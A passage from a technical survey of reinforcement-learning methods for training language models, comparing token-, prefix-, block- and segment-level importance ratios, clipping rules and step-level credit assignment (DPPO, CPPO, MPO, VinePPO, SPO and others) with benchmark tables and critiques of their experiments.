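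Further runs confirmed that training with the exact product is unstable, and that excluding ratios outside 0.67 to 1.49 only delays the collapse. Multiplying the current token's ratio by the geometric mean of the prefix ratios also failed. This weight is closer to the theory because it keeps the full correction for the current token, but it does not suit a narrow clipping range. A single token's ratio often differs from 1 by 3%, a hundred times the final clipping limit of 0.0003, so the failure is weak evidence against the weight.

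The clipping experiments support a range that depends on position. A fixed range of 0.2 was too wide for late tokens, and training became unstable. Using GSPO's narrow range throughout was too restrictive for early tokens, and the model's output quickly became less varied. Removing clipping led to a sudden collapse.

### Measuring the change in probability directly

DPPO keeps the token ratio as the weight but replaces PPO's clipping test. For the distributions at one position,

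$$D_{\text{TV}}=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y_t\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\big[\,|r_t-1|\,\big],$$

so PPO's test on $|r_t-1|$ estimates the total variation distance from a single sampled token. Qi and colleagues argue that this estimate is too crude for a vocabulary full of rare tokens. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, its ratio is 100 and PPO clips it, although only about 1% of the probability has moved. If a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, its ratio is 0.81 and PPO allows it, although 19% has moved.

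DPPO drops a token only if the measured distance exceeds a threshold. Computing the distance over the full vocabulary would take too much memory, so Qi and colleagues offer two approximations. The binary version uses only the sampled token and computes $|\pi_\theta(y_t)-\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)|$. The top-K version compares the two policies' probabilities for the rollout policy's 20 most likely tokens, the sampled token, and all other tokens combined. Both can underestimate the true distance but never overestimate it, and they performed about equally well.

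*Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) describes the binary rule as a limit on the absolute change in probability, whereas PPO limits the relative change. Under DPPO with a threshold of 0.15, a token's probability can rise from 0.01 to 0.16, while PPO with a clipping range of 0.2 stops it at 0.012. A probability of 0.99 can fall to 0.84 under DPPO and to 0.79 under PPO. But DPPO's objective does not cap the weight, so a token with a negative advantage and a ratio of 900 still enters the update at full weight, as it does under PPO.

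To test stability, Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems that it could already solve at least occasionally, so a stable method should approach 100% accuracy. DPPO came close, while unclipped token ratios, CISPO and MiniRL all collapsed. MiniRL applies its clipping test to old probabilities that the training software recomputes. DPPO also collapsed when it used those instead of the probabilities from the generation software. This suggests that the limit must cover the mismatch between the training and generation software as well as staleness.

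Qi and colleagues found that a small part of the mask was enough to prevent the collapse. They started from unclipped token ratios and blocked only tokens in wrong answers whose probability had already fallen by at least 0.5. These tokens made up at most 0.5% of updates. Blocking them stabilised training, but blocking only those whose probability had fallen by at least 0.8 did not.

Another experiment removed GRPO's clipping for tokens with a probability below 0.1, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model learned noticeably faster. Removing only the upper limit helped little. Removing only the lower limit sped up early learning but later made the output less varied, until accuracy fell. Removing both limits worked best, which supports the claim that PPO restricts rare tokens too much.

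In five larger training setups, DPPO learned faster and more stably than GRPO and CISPO on AIME 2024 and 2025. On a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, DPPO without Routing Replay beat both methods even when they used it.

### A running budget

DPPO lets the policy change by up to the same amount at every token, regardless of what came before. Mao and colleagues object that many small changes can together take the policy far from the text it is training on, and that a change near the start affects more of the response than one near the end. CPPO adds two rules, one to address each objection.

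Let $D_t$ be DPPO's distance at token $t$ and $w_t$ a weight that falls in a straight line from 1 at the first token to 0.8 at the last. CPPO keeps running totals of the weighted distances, $S_t=\sum_{j\le t}w_jD_j$, and of the weights, $W_t=\sum_{j\le t}w_j$. A token that is moving further away keeps its gradient only if

$$w_tD_t\le\min\big\{\delta,\ \delta+\delta_bW_{t-1}-S_{t-1}\big\}.$$

The first limit, $\delta$, applies to each token. The second tightens once the average distance over the prefix exceeds $\delta_b$.

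The settings for the post-trained 1.7-billion-parameter model were $\delta=0.15$ and $\delta_b=0.015$. Suppose the weights are close to 1. If the first 100 tokens have an average distance of 0.015, the next token has its full allowance of 0.15. At an average of 0.016, the prefix is 0.1 over budget and the allowance falls to 0.05. At 0.0165, it is zero. After 1,000 tokens, an average of 0.01515 is enough to reduce the allowance to zero, so the budget becomes almost a fixed cap on the running average. Masked tokens still count towards the total, and the restriction lasts until enough tokens with small changes bring the average down.

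Mao and colleagues prove that the two rules tighten the upper bound on the error of the token-level objective. With these settings the bound is eight times smaller than DPPO's, but it is still about 360,000 for 8,000 tokens and a maximum reward of 1. The position weights also follow the theory only loosely. In the bound, a change matters in proportion to the number of tokens left, which differs by a factor of thousands between the start and the end, while CPPO's allowance grows by 25%.

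The experiments are better evidence. CPPO and DPPO used the same distance measure and $\delta$, so they differed only in the two new rules. The table gives each method's best average score, in percent, on AIME 2024, 2025 and 2026. TRM appears in two versions, one that limits the largest divergence in a response and one that limits the average.

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base |
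|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 27.9 | 8.9 | 24.0 | 38.2 |
| MinPRO | 27.7 | 11.0 | 29.7 | 48.1 |
| CISPO | 28.8 | 11.9 | 29.6 | collapsed |
| TRM, largest | 25.2 | 9.7 | 26.7 | 20.3 |
| TRM, average | 26.9 | 11.7 | 28.0 | 49.0 |
| DPPO | 28.2 | 10.9 | 28.9 | 49.2 |
| CPPO | 31.9 | 12.8 | 31.1 | 54.8 |

CPPO beat DPPO by 1.9 to 5.6 points. Mao and colleagues link the largest gain, on the 30-billion-parameter model, to its longer responses of up to 16,000 tokens. That run also made eight updates per batch, compared with two or four in the others, so training on older data could equally explain the larger gain.

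On the post-trained 1.7-billion-parameter model, the position weights and the budget each improved on DPPO, and using both worked best. Shuffling the position limits within each response lowered the score, so their order matters, not just their variety. On the base version, applying TRM's two thresholds through a running budget worked better than using them to discard whole responses.

For the base models, the budget is less strict than it appears from the formula. CPPO sets $\delta_b$ separately for each response, at the 90th percentile of that response's distances but always between 0.02 and 0.04. A response in which many tokens have changed a lot can therefore get twice the budget of one that has barely changed. This is meant to allow exploration early in training, when distances are large, but it partly undoes the principle that more drift should mean tighter limits.

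### When the dropped correction pays

Siboni (2026), in *Free Everywhere, Exact on Trees*, asks when the missing prefix ratio is worth its extra noise. The study applies an adjustable part of it, with weight

$$(\rho_{1:t-1})^{\alpha}\,r_t.$$

The ratio equals PPO's token ratio at $\alpha=0$ and the full prefix ratio at $\alpha=1$. Unlike MinPRO and TAPO, the method differentiates the prefix, so a later token's advantage can affect the updates to the tokens before it.

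Siboni identifies two conditions for the correction to speed up learning. Later choices must still affect the reward after the policies have had time to diverge, and the best later choice must depend on the earlier text. The two-choice example meets both, since the second letter determines the reward and the right second letter depends on the first. For the correction to also change the final result, an early mistake must be able to make successful responses so rare that the training batches no longer contain any.

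The true gradient could be computed on small artificial problems. In one with six choices and four options each, PPO's expected update after a large policy change had a cosine similarity (1 means the same direction) of only 0.20 with the true gradient. With $\alpha=0.25$ the similarity was 0.53, and the error in the estimated improvement was about a third lower than PPO's. The full correction was unbiased, but its error was about ten times PPO's.

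The partial correction also helped a pretrained model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on a task with six fields to fill in. When the right final choice depended on the first, the correction with $\alpha=0.1$ beat PPO by 6.7 points early in training and did better in all 16 paired runs. When only the final choice mattered, the gain fell to 1.9 points and appeared in half the runs. The full correction scored 0.1 points above PPO on the first version of the task and 4.4 points below it on the second.

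The main application was scheduling, where the policy assigns jobs to machines one decision at a time and earns a reward for meeting a deadline. When data was reused only as much as in published training recipes, the policy changed so little between batches that the correction won only 4 of 60 paired comparisons. Siboni then made 30 passes over each batch during an initial phase and applied the correction only during that phase. On a difficult task with seven machines, this learned faster than both PPO and the same reuse without the correction. The benefit grew as the deadline tightened. On a simpler scheduling task, keeping the correction on for the whole run did worse than PPO.

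The longest of these tasks had 50 decisions, far fewer than the tokens in a reasoning response. Siboni expects the useful value of $\alpha$ to approach zero as responses get longer, and suggests, as an untested hypothesis, that the benefit scales with batch size divided by the square of the length. Going from 8 decisions to 8,000 tokens would then reduce the benefit a millionfold at the same batch size. If that is right, MinPRO and TAPO probably improve results on long responses by limiting the influence of text that has drifted, since neither recovers much of the exact correction.

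## Treating a block of tokens as one action

The ratios discussed so far cover a single token, all the text up to it, or the whole response. Many decisions in a solution take more than one token but less than the whole response. Defining a variable may take five tokens and writing an equation twenty, and often none of those tokens is right or wrong by itself. Several methods therefore treat a block of consecutive tokens as one action.

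The model still generates one token at a time, but in training each block can have its own ratio, advantage and clipping decision. The exact ratio for a block is the product of its token ratios. On average, weighting by this ratio has the same effect as sampling the block from the current policy and everything else from the rollout policy.

A block ratio includes interactions between tokens in the same block but omits interactions between blocks. If we divide a 4,096-token response into blocks of five, only about 0.1% of token pairs fall within the same block. Block ratios could still help if the most important interactions are local, but they can't account for how a variable definition affects an equation 500 tokens later.

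### Macro actions in MA-RLHF

Reinforcement learning researchers were studying actions that last several steps long before language models. They call such an action a macro action or an option, and a decision process with such actions a semi-Markov decision process. *MA-RLHF* (Chai, Sun and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to training on human preferences.

The MA-PPO algorithm replaces the tokens in PPO's objective with blocks. Each block has one ratio, the product of its token ratios, and one advantage, so the ratio and the advantage cover the same tokens. The critic still predicts a value at every token, and the block's value is the average of the predictions within it.

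Chai and colleagues tried four rules for ending a block: after a fixed number of tokens (the default), after a random number (2, 3, 5 or 10), at the end of a grammatical phrase, or when the next token would raise the block's perplexity.

MA-PPO beat PPO at summarising Reddit posts. The reward model's average score was 1.41 with MA-PPO and 0.84 with PPO for a 2-billion-parameter model, and 2.47 and 1.90 for a 7-billion-parameter one. With MA-PPO, the smaller model reached PPO's level in about half as many updates. Human judges preferred MA-PPO's summaries in 74% of comparisons for the smaller model and 69% for the larger, with 50 posts in each test. On the programming benchmark APPS, the larger model's first-attempt success rate was 9.48% with MA-PPO and 6.98% with PPO. The experiments did not include mathematical reasoning.

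Using blocks mattered more than where their boundaries fell. In summarisation, blocks of five tokens scored 1.40, grammatical phrases 1.37 and perplexity-based blocks 1.27, all far above PPO. Phrases did slightly better than fixed blocks in dialogue and programming. Treating the whole summary as one block gave the highest reward-model score, but blocks of five had the best balance of ratings when GPT-4 was the judge.

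These gains probably come more from the change to the advantage than from the block ratio. Training made only one pass over each batch, so most ratios should have been close to 1. The advantage changed much more. Both algorithms used generalised advantage estimation with $\lambda=0.95$, but MA-PPO applies this factor once per block instead of once per token. In a 35-token summary, the final reward has a weight of $0.95^{34}\approx0.17$ in the first token's advantage under PPO, and $0.95^{6}\approx0.74$ under MA-PPO with blocks of five tokens. PPO with $\lambda=0.99$ would give 0.71 without any blocks, but Chai and colleagues did not test that setting.

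### MPO: from a product to a weighted mean

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token-Level Policy Gradients for Complex Reasoning with Large Language Models*, apply blocks to mathematics and programming. Their method, multi-token policy gradient optimization (MPO), keeps PPO's separate advantage for each token and changes the ratio. It starts from the product of the ratios of a token and the $K-1$ tokens after it:

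$$R_t=r_t\,r_{t+1}\cdots r_{t+K-1}.$$

A new block starts at every token, so the blocks overlap and most tokens belong to $K$ of them. MA-PPO's blocks do not overlap.

The product has some theoretical support, because the exact correction for an outcome reward includes the ratios of all later tokens. With $K=5$, however, $R_t$ includes the ratios of only four later tokens, when there may be thousands.

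Xu and colleagues stopped using the product of the token ratios because its variance was too high and too many ratios were clipped. This is surprising for such short blocks. If the token ratios are independent and each has a variance of 0.001, the product of five has a variance of about 0.005. A single ratio then typically differs from 1 by 3% and the product by 7%, both well within PPO's usual clipping range of 20%. MPO's method of estimating the later ratios, described below, may have added more noise.

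MPO replaces the product with a weighted geometric mean:

$$\tilde R_t=\exp\Big(\sum_{n=1}^{K}\beta_n\log r_{t+n-1}\Big),\qquad \sum_{n=1}^{K}\beta_n=1.$$

The first token gets most of the weight, and the weights shrink by a constant factor from the second token on. The best setting on MATH used $K=5$, with a weight of 0.06 on the second token and a decay factor of 0.8, which gives weights of about 0.82, 0.06, 0.05, 0.04 and 0.03.

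The result is close to an ordinary token ratio. In the two-choice example, the response AA has token ratios of 1.4 and 1.6. With weights of 0.85 and 0.15, MPO gives it

$$1.4^{0.85}\times1.6^{0.15}=1.43,$$

while the exact block ratio is 2.24. For AB, with ratios of 1.4 and 0.4, MPO gives 1.16, but the exact ratio is 0.56. MPO therefore gives extra weight to a response that the current policy writes only about half as often as the rollout policy did.

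The formula also changes how training assigns credit. When every ratio is 1, differentiating the objective shows that the gradient of token $t$ has the weight

$$\beta_1\hat A_t+\beta_2\hat A_{t-1}+\cdots+\beta_K\hat A_{t-K+1}.$$

MPO gives each token a weighted average of its own advantage and those of the tokens just before it. This makes MPO differ from PPO even at the first update on a new batch, when the policy has not yet changed since generating the batch and the ratio has nothing to correct. MPO's gains could therefore come from this smoothing as well as from the ratio.

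### The extra prediction heads

MPO gets the probabilities of the later tokens from extra prediction heads. The main model predicts the next token. The first head uses the main model's internal state and that token to predict the token after it, and each further head predicts one token further ahead. The heads start as copies of the main model's last layer and output layer.

A warm-up of about 12 minutes trains the heads on reference solutions while the main model stays frozen. Reinforcement learning then takes about seven hours. The finished model does not use the heads when it generates answers, but they increase the resources needed for training. With $K=5$, they increase the number of parameters by 41% for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and by 105% for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

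The formula does not need these heads, because the main model already computes the same probabilities when it processes the stored response. Using the heads instead introduces prediction errors. Xu and colleagues found larger gradients when the heads made worse predictions, and suggest that these errors can destabilise training.

### What the MPO experiments show

Xu and colleagues compared MPO with PPO, GRPO and DAPO on three models. MPO did best in most comparisons on GSM8K and MATH, although the 7-billion-parameter model was close to the other methods on GSM8K. For programming, they trained on MBPP and tested on the 164 problems of HumanEval. Converting the reported percentages gives the number of problems solved:

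| Model | Before training | GRPO | DAPO | PPO | MPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 58 | 61 | 65 | 64 | 66 |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 74 | 97 | 99 | 98 | 105 |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen, 7B | 113 | 133 | 134 | 132 | 138 |

MPO solved two, seven and six more problems than PPO, and one, six and four more than the best alternative. On a test of this size, sampling error alone is about four percentage points, or six problems, for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. MPO's lead in all three comparisons is encouraging, but the gains are too small to establish that treating blocks as single actions helps.

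A second set of tests varied the block length for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, with and without a critic that also used the extra heads. This critic combined the value predictions from several heads into one estimate.

| Benchmark and critic | $K=2$ | $K=3$ | $K=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, ordinary critic | 87.1% | 87.5% | 88.2% |
| GSM8K, multi-token critic | 87.9% | 87.5% | 88.2% |
| MATH, ordinary critic | 77.1% | 75.3% | 78.9% |
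| MATH, multi-token critic | 77.3% | 75.6% | 76.2% |

Longer blocks helped slightly on GSM8K but not consistently on MATH, where three-token blocks did worse than two-token blocks. The multi-token critic made little difference except at $K=5$ on MATH, where it lowered the score by 2.7 points.

Giving the later tokens a small share of the total weight worked best in Xu and colleagues' tests. On GSM8K, they report the best results when this share was 10% to 20%. On MATH, they tried nine combinations of initial weight and decay. The three that gave the later tokens between 16% and 21% of the weight scored 78.5% to 78.9%, and the other six scored 74.5% to 77.3%. The 78.9% for $K=5$ in the table is the best of these nine scores, so some of its lead over shorter blocks may come from tuning.

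Performance fell when the later tokens got much more than a fifth of the weight. This suggests that a block may not be the right unit of action, since one might expect the tokens in such a unit to count about equally. Noise from the extra heads could also explain the drop, because a larger weight on the later tokens increases the influence of the heads' errors.

MPO reduced the variance of the ratio and the share of ratios clipped, but any average of partly independent ratios would do the same. If the token ratios were independent, the weights given above would reduce the variance by 31%. As with GSPO, these reductions are therefore not evidence that the correction is more accurate.

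The theoretical argument for MPO has a similar gap. An appendix derives a bias that shrinks as $K$ grows, but this bias is in an advantage estimate, while MPO changes the ratio. The estimate uses a $K$-step return, which is the sum of the next $K$ rewards and the critic's prediction of the return after them. The prediction's error is multiplied by $\gamma^K$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. At $\gamma=1$, the usual value for language models, $\gamma^K$ is 1 for any $K$, so this factor doesn't reduce the error.

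Each training iteration takes longer with MPO than with PPO. With $K=5$, it took 33.3 seconds instead of 25.6 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and 28.3 instead of 19.1 for the Llama model. GRPO with four responses per prompt took 43.7 seconds on the larger model.

### Blocks that follow the model's uncertainty

MPO's blocks have a fixed length, so one may start in the middle of an equation and end in the next sentence. *Segment-Aligned Policy Optimization for Multi-Modal Reasoning* instead tries to make each reasoning step an action. Its method and the token-level method in *Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) are both abbreviated SAPO.

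Segment-aligned optimization ranks the tokens of a response by entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next token, and ends a segment at each token in the top 30%. Each segment has one advantage and one ratio, which is the geometric mean of its token ratios. The critic trains only on its predictions at the segment boundaries.

Uncertain tokens may mark points where a solution can take different directions. As evidence, the study shows that these tokens coincide with large changes in the critic's predicted value more often than they would by chance. But PPO critics have been poor at recognising which steps help a solution, so a jump in predicted value may not mean the true chance of success has changed.

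The segments are also much shorter than reasoning steps. If 30% of tokens end a segment, the average segment has 3.3 tokens, fewer than MPO's best block. The method might separate the parts of an equation, but it will rarely treat a complete reasoning step as one action.

The main experiments trained Qwen models on geometry problems with diagrams, with four updates per batch. The table gives average accuracy on six benchmarks that combine images and text. "Repaired PPO" is PPO with Yuan and colleagues' two changes to the critic.

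| Method | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.2% | 37.9% |
| PPO | 31.2% | 42.4% |
| Repaired PPO | 35.2% | 44.2% |
| GRPO | 38.0% | 46.0% |
| Segment-aligned optimization | 40.2% | 46.9% |

The new method's large lead over PPO comes partly from unequal settings. PPO used $\lambda=0.95$ per token, while the new method used 0.99 per segment. Over 100 tokens, the weight of the final reward falls to 0.006 with PPO but only to about 0.74 with the new method. The repaired PPO is a fairer comparison because it used 0.99 per token, which gives a weight of 0.37. The comparison with GRPO does not have this problem, and there the new method leads by 2.3 points for the smaller model and 0.9 for the larger.

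The method also did better than PPO, GRPO and two segment-based methods on text-only mathematics. On MATH500, a 1.1-billion-parameter model trained with it scored 7.5 points higher than with PPO and 2.6 points higher than with VinePPO. But the scores for the other methods came from earlier papers, so differences in the training setup may explain some of the gain.

Two further tests on the 7-billion-parameter model changed the ratio or the boundaries while keeping the rest of the method:

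| Version | Geo3K | LogicVista | MathVerse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy boundaries, segment ratio | 52.8% | 47.3% | 45.8% |
| Entropy boundaries, token ratio | 47.9% | 44.1% | 43.9% |
| Boundaries at numbered steps, segment ratio | 41.6% | 48.1% | 42.8% |
| Boundaries at line breaks, segment ratio | 41.6% | 46.1% | 42.1% |
| Boundaries set by low-probability tokens, segment ratio | 44.4% | 45.0% | 41.6% |
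| GRPO | 51.6% | 45.9% | 44.8% |
| Before training | 42.6% | 39.2% | 30.6% |

The first two rows are the best evidence here for a block-level ratio. With the same segments and type of advantage, using the segment ratio added 1.9 to 4.8 points. Without the segment ratio, the method scored below GRPO on all three benchmarks. However, the comparison changes both the weight and the unit of clipping, so it doesn't separate their effects.

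The boundary test is evidence against the claim that reasoning steps are the natural unit. Line breaks and numbered steps come closest to what a reader would call a step, but the models trained with them scored below the untrained model on Geo3K, the source of the training problems. Numbered steps did best on LogicVista, but their lead over entropy boundaries was only about four problems out of roughly 450. Numbered steps and line breaks also produce much longer segments, so the test does not separate the effect of boundary position from that of segment length.

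### Changing only the ratio

Methods that keep GRPO's whole-response advantage provide a cleaner test, because moving a block boundary in them does not change credit. *SSPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) splits responses at blank lines and gives each part the geometric mean of its token ratios. Replacing GSPO's ratio with this one raised the average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 44.4% to 45.5% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and from 53.8% to 54.0% for a 7-billion-parameter one. Nearly all of the smaller model's gain comes from about four of the 83 AMC problems.

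Clipping complicates even this comparison. GSPO clipped almost no tokens in these runs, but it clipped far more tokens than GRPO in the Qwen team's experiments. The clipping range was probably too wide for a ratio averaged over a whole response. Ratios averaged over shorter parts vary more, so the same range will clip more of them, and the extra clipping could help even if the new weight does not.

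*Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the report on the Ling 2.0 models, describes a similar method called LPO, which splits responses at punctuation marks and clips each sentence's ratio at 3% above and below 1. Reward rose more smoothly with LPO than with GRPO or two versions of GSPO, and accuracy on AIME 2025 was higher. One of the GSPO versions weighted all tokens equally, as LPO does, so the averaging of the loss probably doesn't explain all of the difference.

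*HISPO* places its segment boundaries at entropy peaks at least 64 tokens apart. It also makes a segment's total weight depend on its entropy and not its length, so if a 100-token segment and a 1,000-token segment have the same average entropy, each token in the shorter one has ten times the weight. In a retest of the selected HISPO and GSPO models with fresh samples, HISPO's average accuracy was 0.25 points higher than GSPO's, with a 95% interval from $-1.48$ to $+2.01$. The paper acknowledges that it did not compare its boundaries with fixed or random ones, or its weights with uniform ones.

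These methods differ in several respects besides the length of a block:

| Method | End of a block | Ratio | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| MA-PPO | fixed length by default | product | one per block, from a critic |
| MPO | fixed length, with overlaps | weighted geometric mean | one per token, from a critic |
| Segment-aligned optimization | uncertain token | geometric mean | one per segment, from a critic |
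| SSPO | blank line | geometric mean | whole response |
| LPO | punctuation mark | geometric mean | whole response |
| HISPO | peak in uncertainty | geometric mean | whole response, weighted by segment |

A fair test of block-level ratios would keep the advantage, the averaging of the loss and the number of updates per batch the same in every run. For the advantage, the simplest choice is GRPO's single value for the whole response, with all token probabilities taken from the main model. Only the number of tokens that share a ratio would vary, from one to the whole response. Each run would need several updates per batch, because the choice of ratio hardly matters at the first update.

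The effect of clipping should be tested separately from that of the importance weight. One set of runs could use the same token-level clipping test and change only the weight. Another could change only the unit of clipping, with the clipping range adjusted so that each run drops the same share of tokens. Testing both the product and the geometric mean of the token ratios would show whether an exact correction within a block is better than a less variable one.

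Two controls would help explain any gain. The first would use blocks with the same lengths as the reasoning steps but randomly placed boundaries. If these worked equally well, the benefit would come from averaging and not from the structure of the solution. The second would remove the ratio from the weight. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) argues that training can remain stable without this correction. Its method instead excludes samples with extreme likelihoods, and was stable with up to 16 updates per batch on models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Each setting would also need several random seeds and a separate set of problems for choosing the checkpoint, since many of the differences reported so far are only a few problems.

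## Separate advantages for reasoning steps and segments

Several methods keep PPO's ratio and clipping for single tokens but give each step or segment of a response its own advantage. PPO's critic is meant to provide these advantages, but critics' estimates have been a poor guide to which steps of a solution matter. Another option is to measure a step's effect by sampling.

### Measuring what a step contributes

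Training software can estimate the value of a partial response without a critic by having the model complete the solution several times from a boundary between two steps and calculating the share of correct answers. This is called a Monte Carlo estimate because it uses random samples. A step's advantage is the success rate at its end minus the rate at its start, and every token in the step receives that advantage.

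Suppose a wrong answer has four steps, with success rates of 0.5, 0.5, 0.9, 0.1 and 0 at successive boundaries. The standard errors below assume nine continuations at each boundary except the last, which needs none because the final answer is known.

| Step | Rate before | Rate after | Credit | Standard error of the credit | Whole-response advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.24 | −0.5 |
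| 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | +0.4 | 0.19 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.8 | 0.14 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.10 | −0.5 |

Suppose a response with a wrong final answer has a promising approach in its second step and a serious mistake in its third. A method that assigns one advantage to the whole response penalises both steps equally. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, so if half the group is correct, each step in this response gets an advantage of −1.

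With nine continuations, the standard error of a single success rate can reach 0.17. A credit is the difference between two rates, so its standard error can reach 0.24. The mistake in step 3 stands out, but small credits are unreliable. If the true rate is 0.5 both before and after a step, the two estimates match only 19% of the time, so a step that changed nothing usually receives nonzero credit. Near a rate of 0.5, reducing the standard error of a credit to 0.05 would take 200 continuations per boundary.

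These errors are random, whereas a critic's errors can be systematic. Averaged over many responses, step credit gives the correct policy gradient. The proof is the same as for equal credit, with the value at the start of the step as the baseline. The proof requires on-policy training and a rule for ending steps that depends only on text already written. Under these conditions, the choice of step boundaries affects the noise and the amount of computation, but not the average direction of the update.

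### VinePPO

Kazemnejad and colleagues replaced PPO's critic with this procedure in VinePPO, which splits each solution into reasoning steps with simple rules, such as cutting at line breaks, and samples nine continuations at each boundary. VinePPO uses the continuations only to estimate values and trains the policy on the original responses, with PPO's token ratios and clipping.

The procedure requires a lot of sampling. Solutions to MATH problems have about eight steps on average. If the steps are equally long, assigning credit within one response takes as many tokens as 31.5 additional full responses, with nine continuations sampled at each of the seven inner boundaries. The amount of sampling grows linearly with the number of steps, so a response with 100 steps would need the equivalent of about 445 additional full responses.

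The slowdown was smaller than expected from these figures, since sampling is only part of each training iteration and the software can generate many continuations in parallel. VinePPO's iterations took up to five times as long as PPO's for a 1.1-billion-parameter model and up to twice as long for a 7-billion-parameter one. VinePPO still outperformed PPO on both GSM8K and MATH. It reached PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time with the smaller model and two thirds of the time with the larger.

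In the accuracy comparisons, each method trained on the same number of responses, although VinePPO sampled far more text. The time comparison accounts for this extra sampling, but it compares VinePPO only with PPO, whose critic was inaccurate in these experiments. A time comparison with GRPO would be a harder test because GRPO needs neither a critic nor continuations.

### Segment Policy Optimization with fewer boundaries

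Guo and colleagues reduce the computation by choosing segment boundaries more selectively. The first version of their method, SPO-chain, is for short solutions. It counts the tokens to which the model gave a probability below 0.9 and ends a segment after every fifth one. It then samples nine continuations at each boundary, as VinePPO does.

The method counts uncertain tokens because a confident choice cannot change the value much. The value before a token is an average over all next tokens, so a token with probability $p$ can change it by at most $1-p$. In one of the paper's examples, a model calculating the value of 24 maple trees at \$300 each wrote "600" instead of "24". It was uncertain at the digit 6, where the mistake began.

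SPO-chain also masks every token with a probability of 0.9 or more, so each segment's advantage updates only its uncertain tokens. Guo and colleagues tested the mask and the segment advantages separately on GSM8K with a 1.1-billion-parameter model:

| Advantage | Without the mask | With the mask |
|---|---|---|
| Whole response (GRPO) | 45.7% | 53.6% |
| Segment (SPO-chain) | 55.0% | 56.7% |

SPO-chain's full lead over GRPO was 11 points, but it fell to 3.1 points when both methods used the mask. The mask, which needs no extra sampling, therefore provided most of the benefit.

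However, masking changes the average update. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.95. The mask removes the update if the model samples that token but keeps it if the model samples a rarer one. Errors from equal credit then no longer average out at that position, so a rare token can gain or lose probability because of what happened elsewhere in the response. Guo and colleagues suggest that the mask may have helped anyway by reducing overfitting. In their GRPO run, training accuracy kept rising while validation accuracy levelled off early and the model produced fewer and fewer distinct responses.

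SPO-chain also scored higher than VinePPO on GSM8K and spent less time generating text. With a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH, the two scored about the same, but SPO-chain used far fewer segments.

Ending a segment after every second uncertain token was only slightly better than after every fifth, while ending one after every hundredth was much worse. The standard version also outperformed splitting each response at line breaks or into three equal parts. It used a smaller sampling budget than the three-part version, which implies that it averaged fewer than three segments per response. One or two well-placed boundaries were apparently enough for most of the gain on these short problems.

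### The tree version

VinePPO and SPO-chain discard their continuations after counting the correct answers. SPO-tree, the version of SPO for long solutions, also trains on its continuations. For each question, it samples six openings, six continuations of each opening, and six completions of each continuation, for a total of 216 finished responses. An opening's value is the average reward of the 36 responses that begin with it, and a continuation's value is the average reward of its six completions. Each segment's advantage is its value minus the average value of the six segments with the same parent.

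Sharing openings between responses reduces the number of tokens that must be generated. In the MATH experiments, segments in the first two layers had 600 tokens each. If every response reached a limit of 2,048 tokens, the tree would contain about 208,000 generated tokens, compared with 442,000 for 216 separate responses. At a limit of 4,096, the reduction falls from 53% to 26%, because the unshared last layer makes up more of the text. Each response's last-layer text is also a single segment, so in a 10,000-token response, 88% of the tokens would share one advantage, which is close to whole-response credit.

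Guo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with a limit of 2,000 tokens and then 4,000, and tested it on the 500 problems of MATH500:

| Token limit during the test | Before training | GRPO | SPO-tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 56.6% | 62.0% | 73.6% |
| 4,000 | 74.0% | 75.2% | 82.8% |
| 32,000 | 83.8% | 84.0% | 84.8% |

SPO-tree's lead nearly disappears when the model has enough tokens to finish its answers, falling to four problems out of 500. The model seems to have learned mainly to reach answers in fewer tokens. Guo and colleagues attribute this to more precise credit, but SPO-tree used the mask in these runs and GRPO did not. On GSM8K, the mask alone raised GRPO's accuracy by 7.9 points, so the MATH500 results do not show how much segment credit contributed.

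Trees with four, six or eight branches at each point gave similar results for the same training time. Models trained with smaller trees improved faster at first, perhaps because they covered more questions, but those trained with larger trees overtook them later.

Training at once on 216 responses to the same question could cause overfitting, so SPO-tree spreads them over eight iterations. This makes some of the data stale, and the token ratio only partly corrects for that.

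### Shapley values

If a step's credit is the change in success rate, the step that completes a joint effect gets all the credit for it. Suppose the model solves a problem 20% of the time when it has written neither or only one of two ideas, and always solves it when it has written both. If it writes them one after the other, the first gets a credit of 0 and the second gets +0.8.

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, instead divides joint credit by averaging each participant's contribution over every order in which the participants could join. In this example, each idea adds 0 when it comes first and 0.8 when it comes second, so each receives +0.4.

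*SSVPO* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applies a sequential version to reasoning. It rearranges the steps of a solution into alternative chains and measures what each step adds. Steps with zero credit may be removed to shorten the reasoning. On seven benchmarks, SSVPO outperformed RLOO, GRPO, DAPO, VinePPO and Segment Policy Optimization. Its largest gains over what the paper calls "vanilla methods" were 11.6% in accuracy and 18.1% in tokens saved. These figures do not show how far SSVPO outperformed VinePPO.

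Computing exact Shapley values requires a success rate for every subset of steps. Eight steps have 256 subsets and 20 have more than a million, so methods for long solutions have to approximate the values. Rearranging steps can also produce text that the model would rarely write, such as an equation that uses a variable before its definition.

Shapley credit also differs from the true advantage. In the two-idea example, the first idea's true advantage is 0 until the policy learns to follow it with the second. Shapley credit rewards the first idea before then, but it may be a biased estimate of the current policy's advantage. Li and colleagues report a proof that their values are consistent with PPO when used as an advantage baseline.

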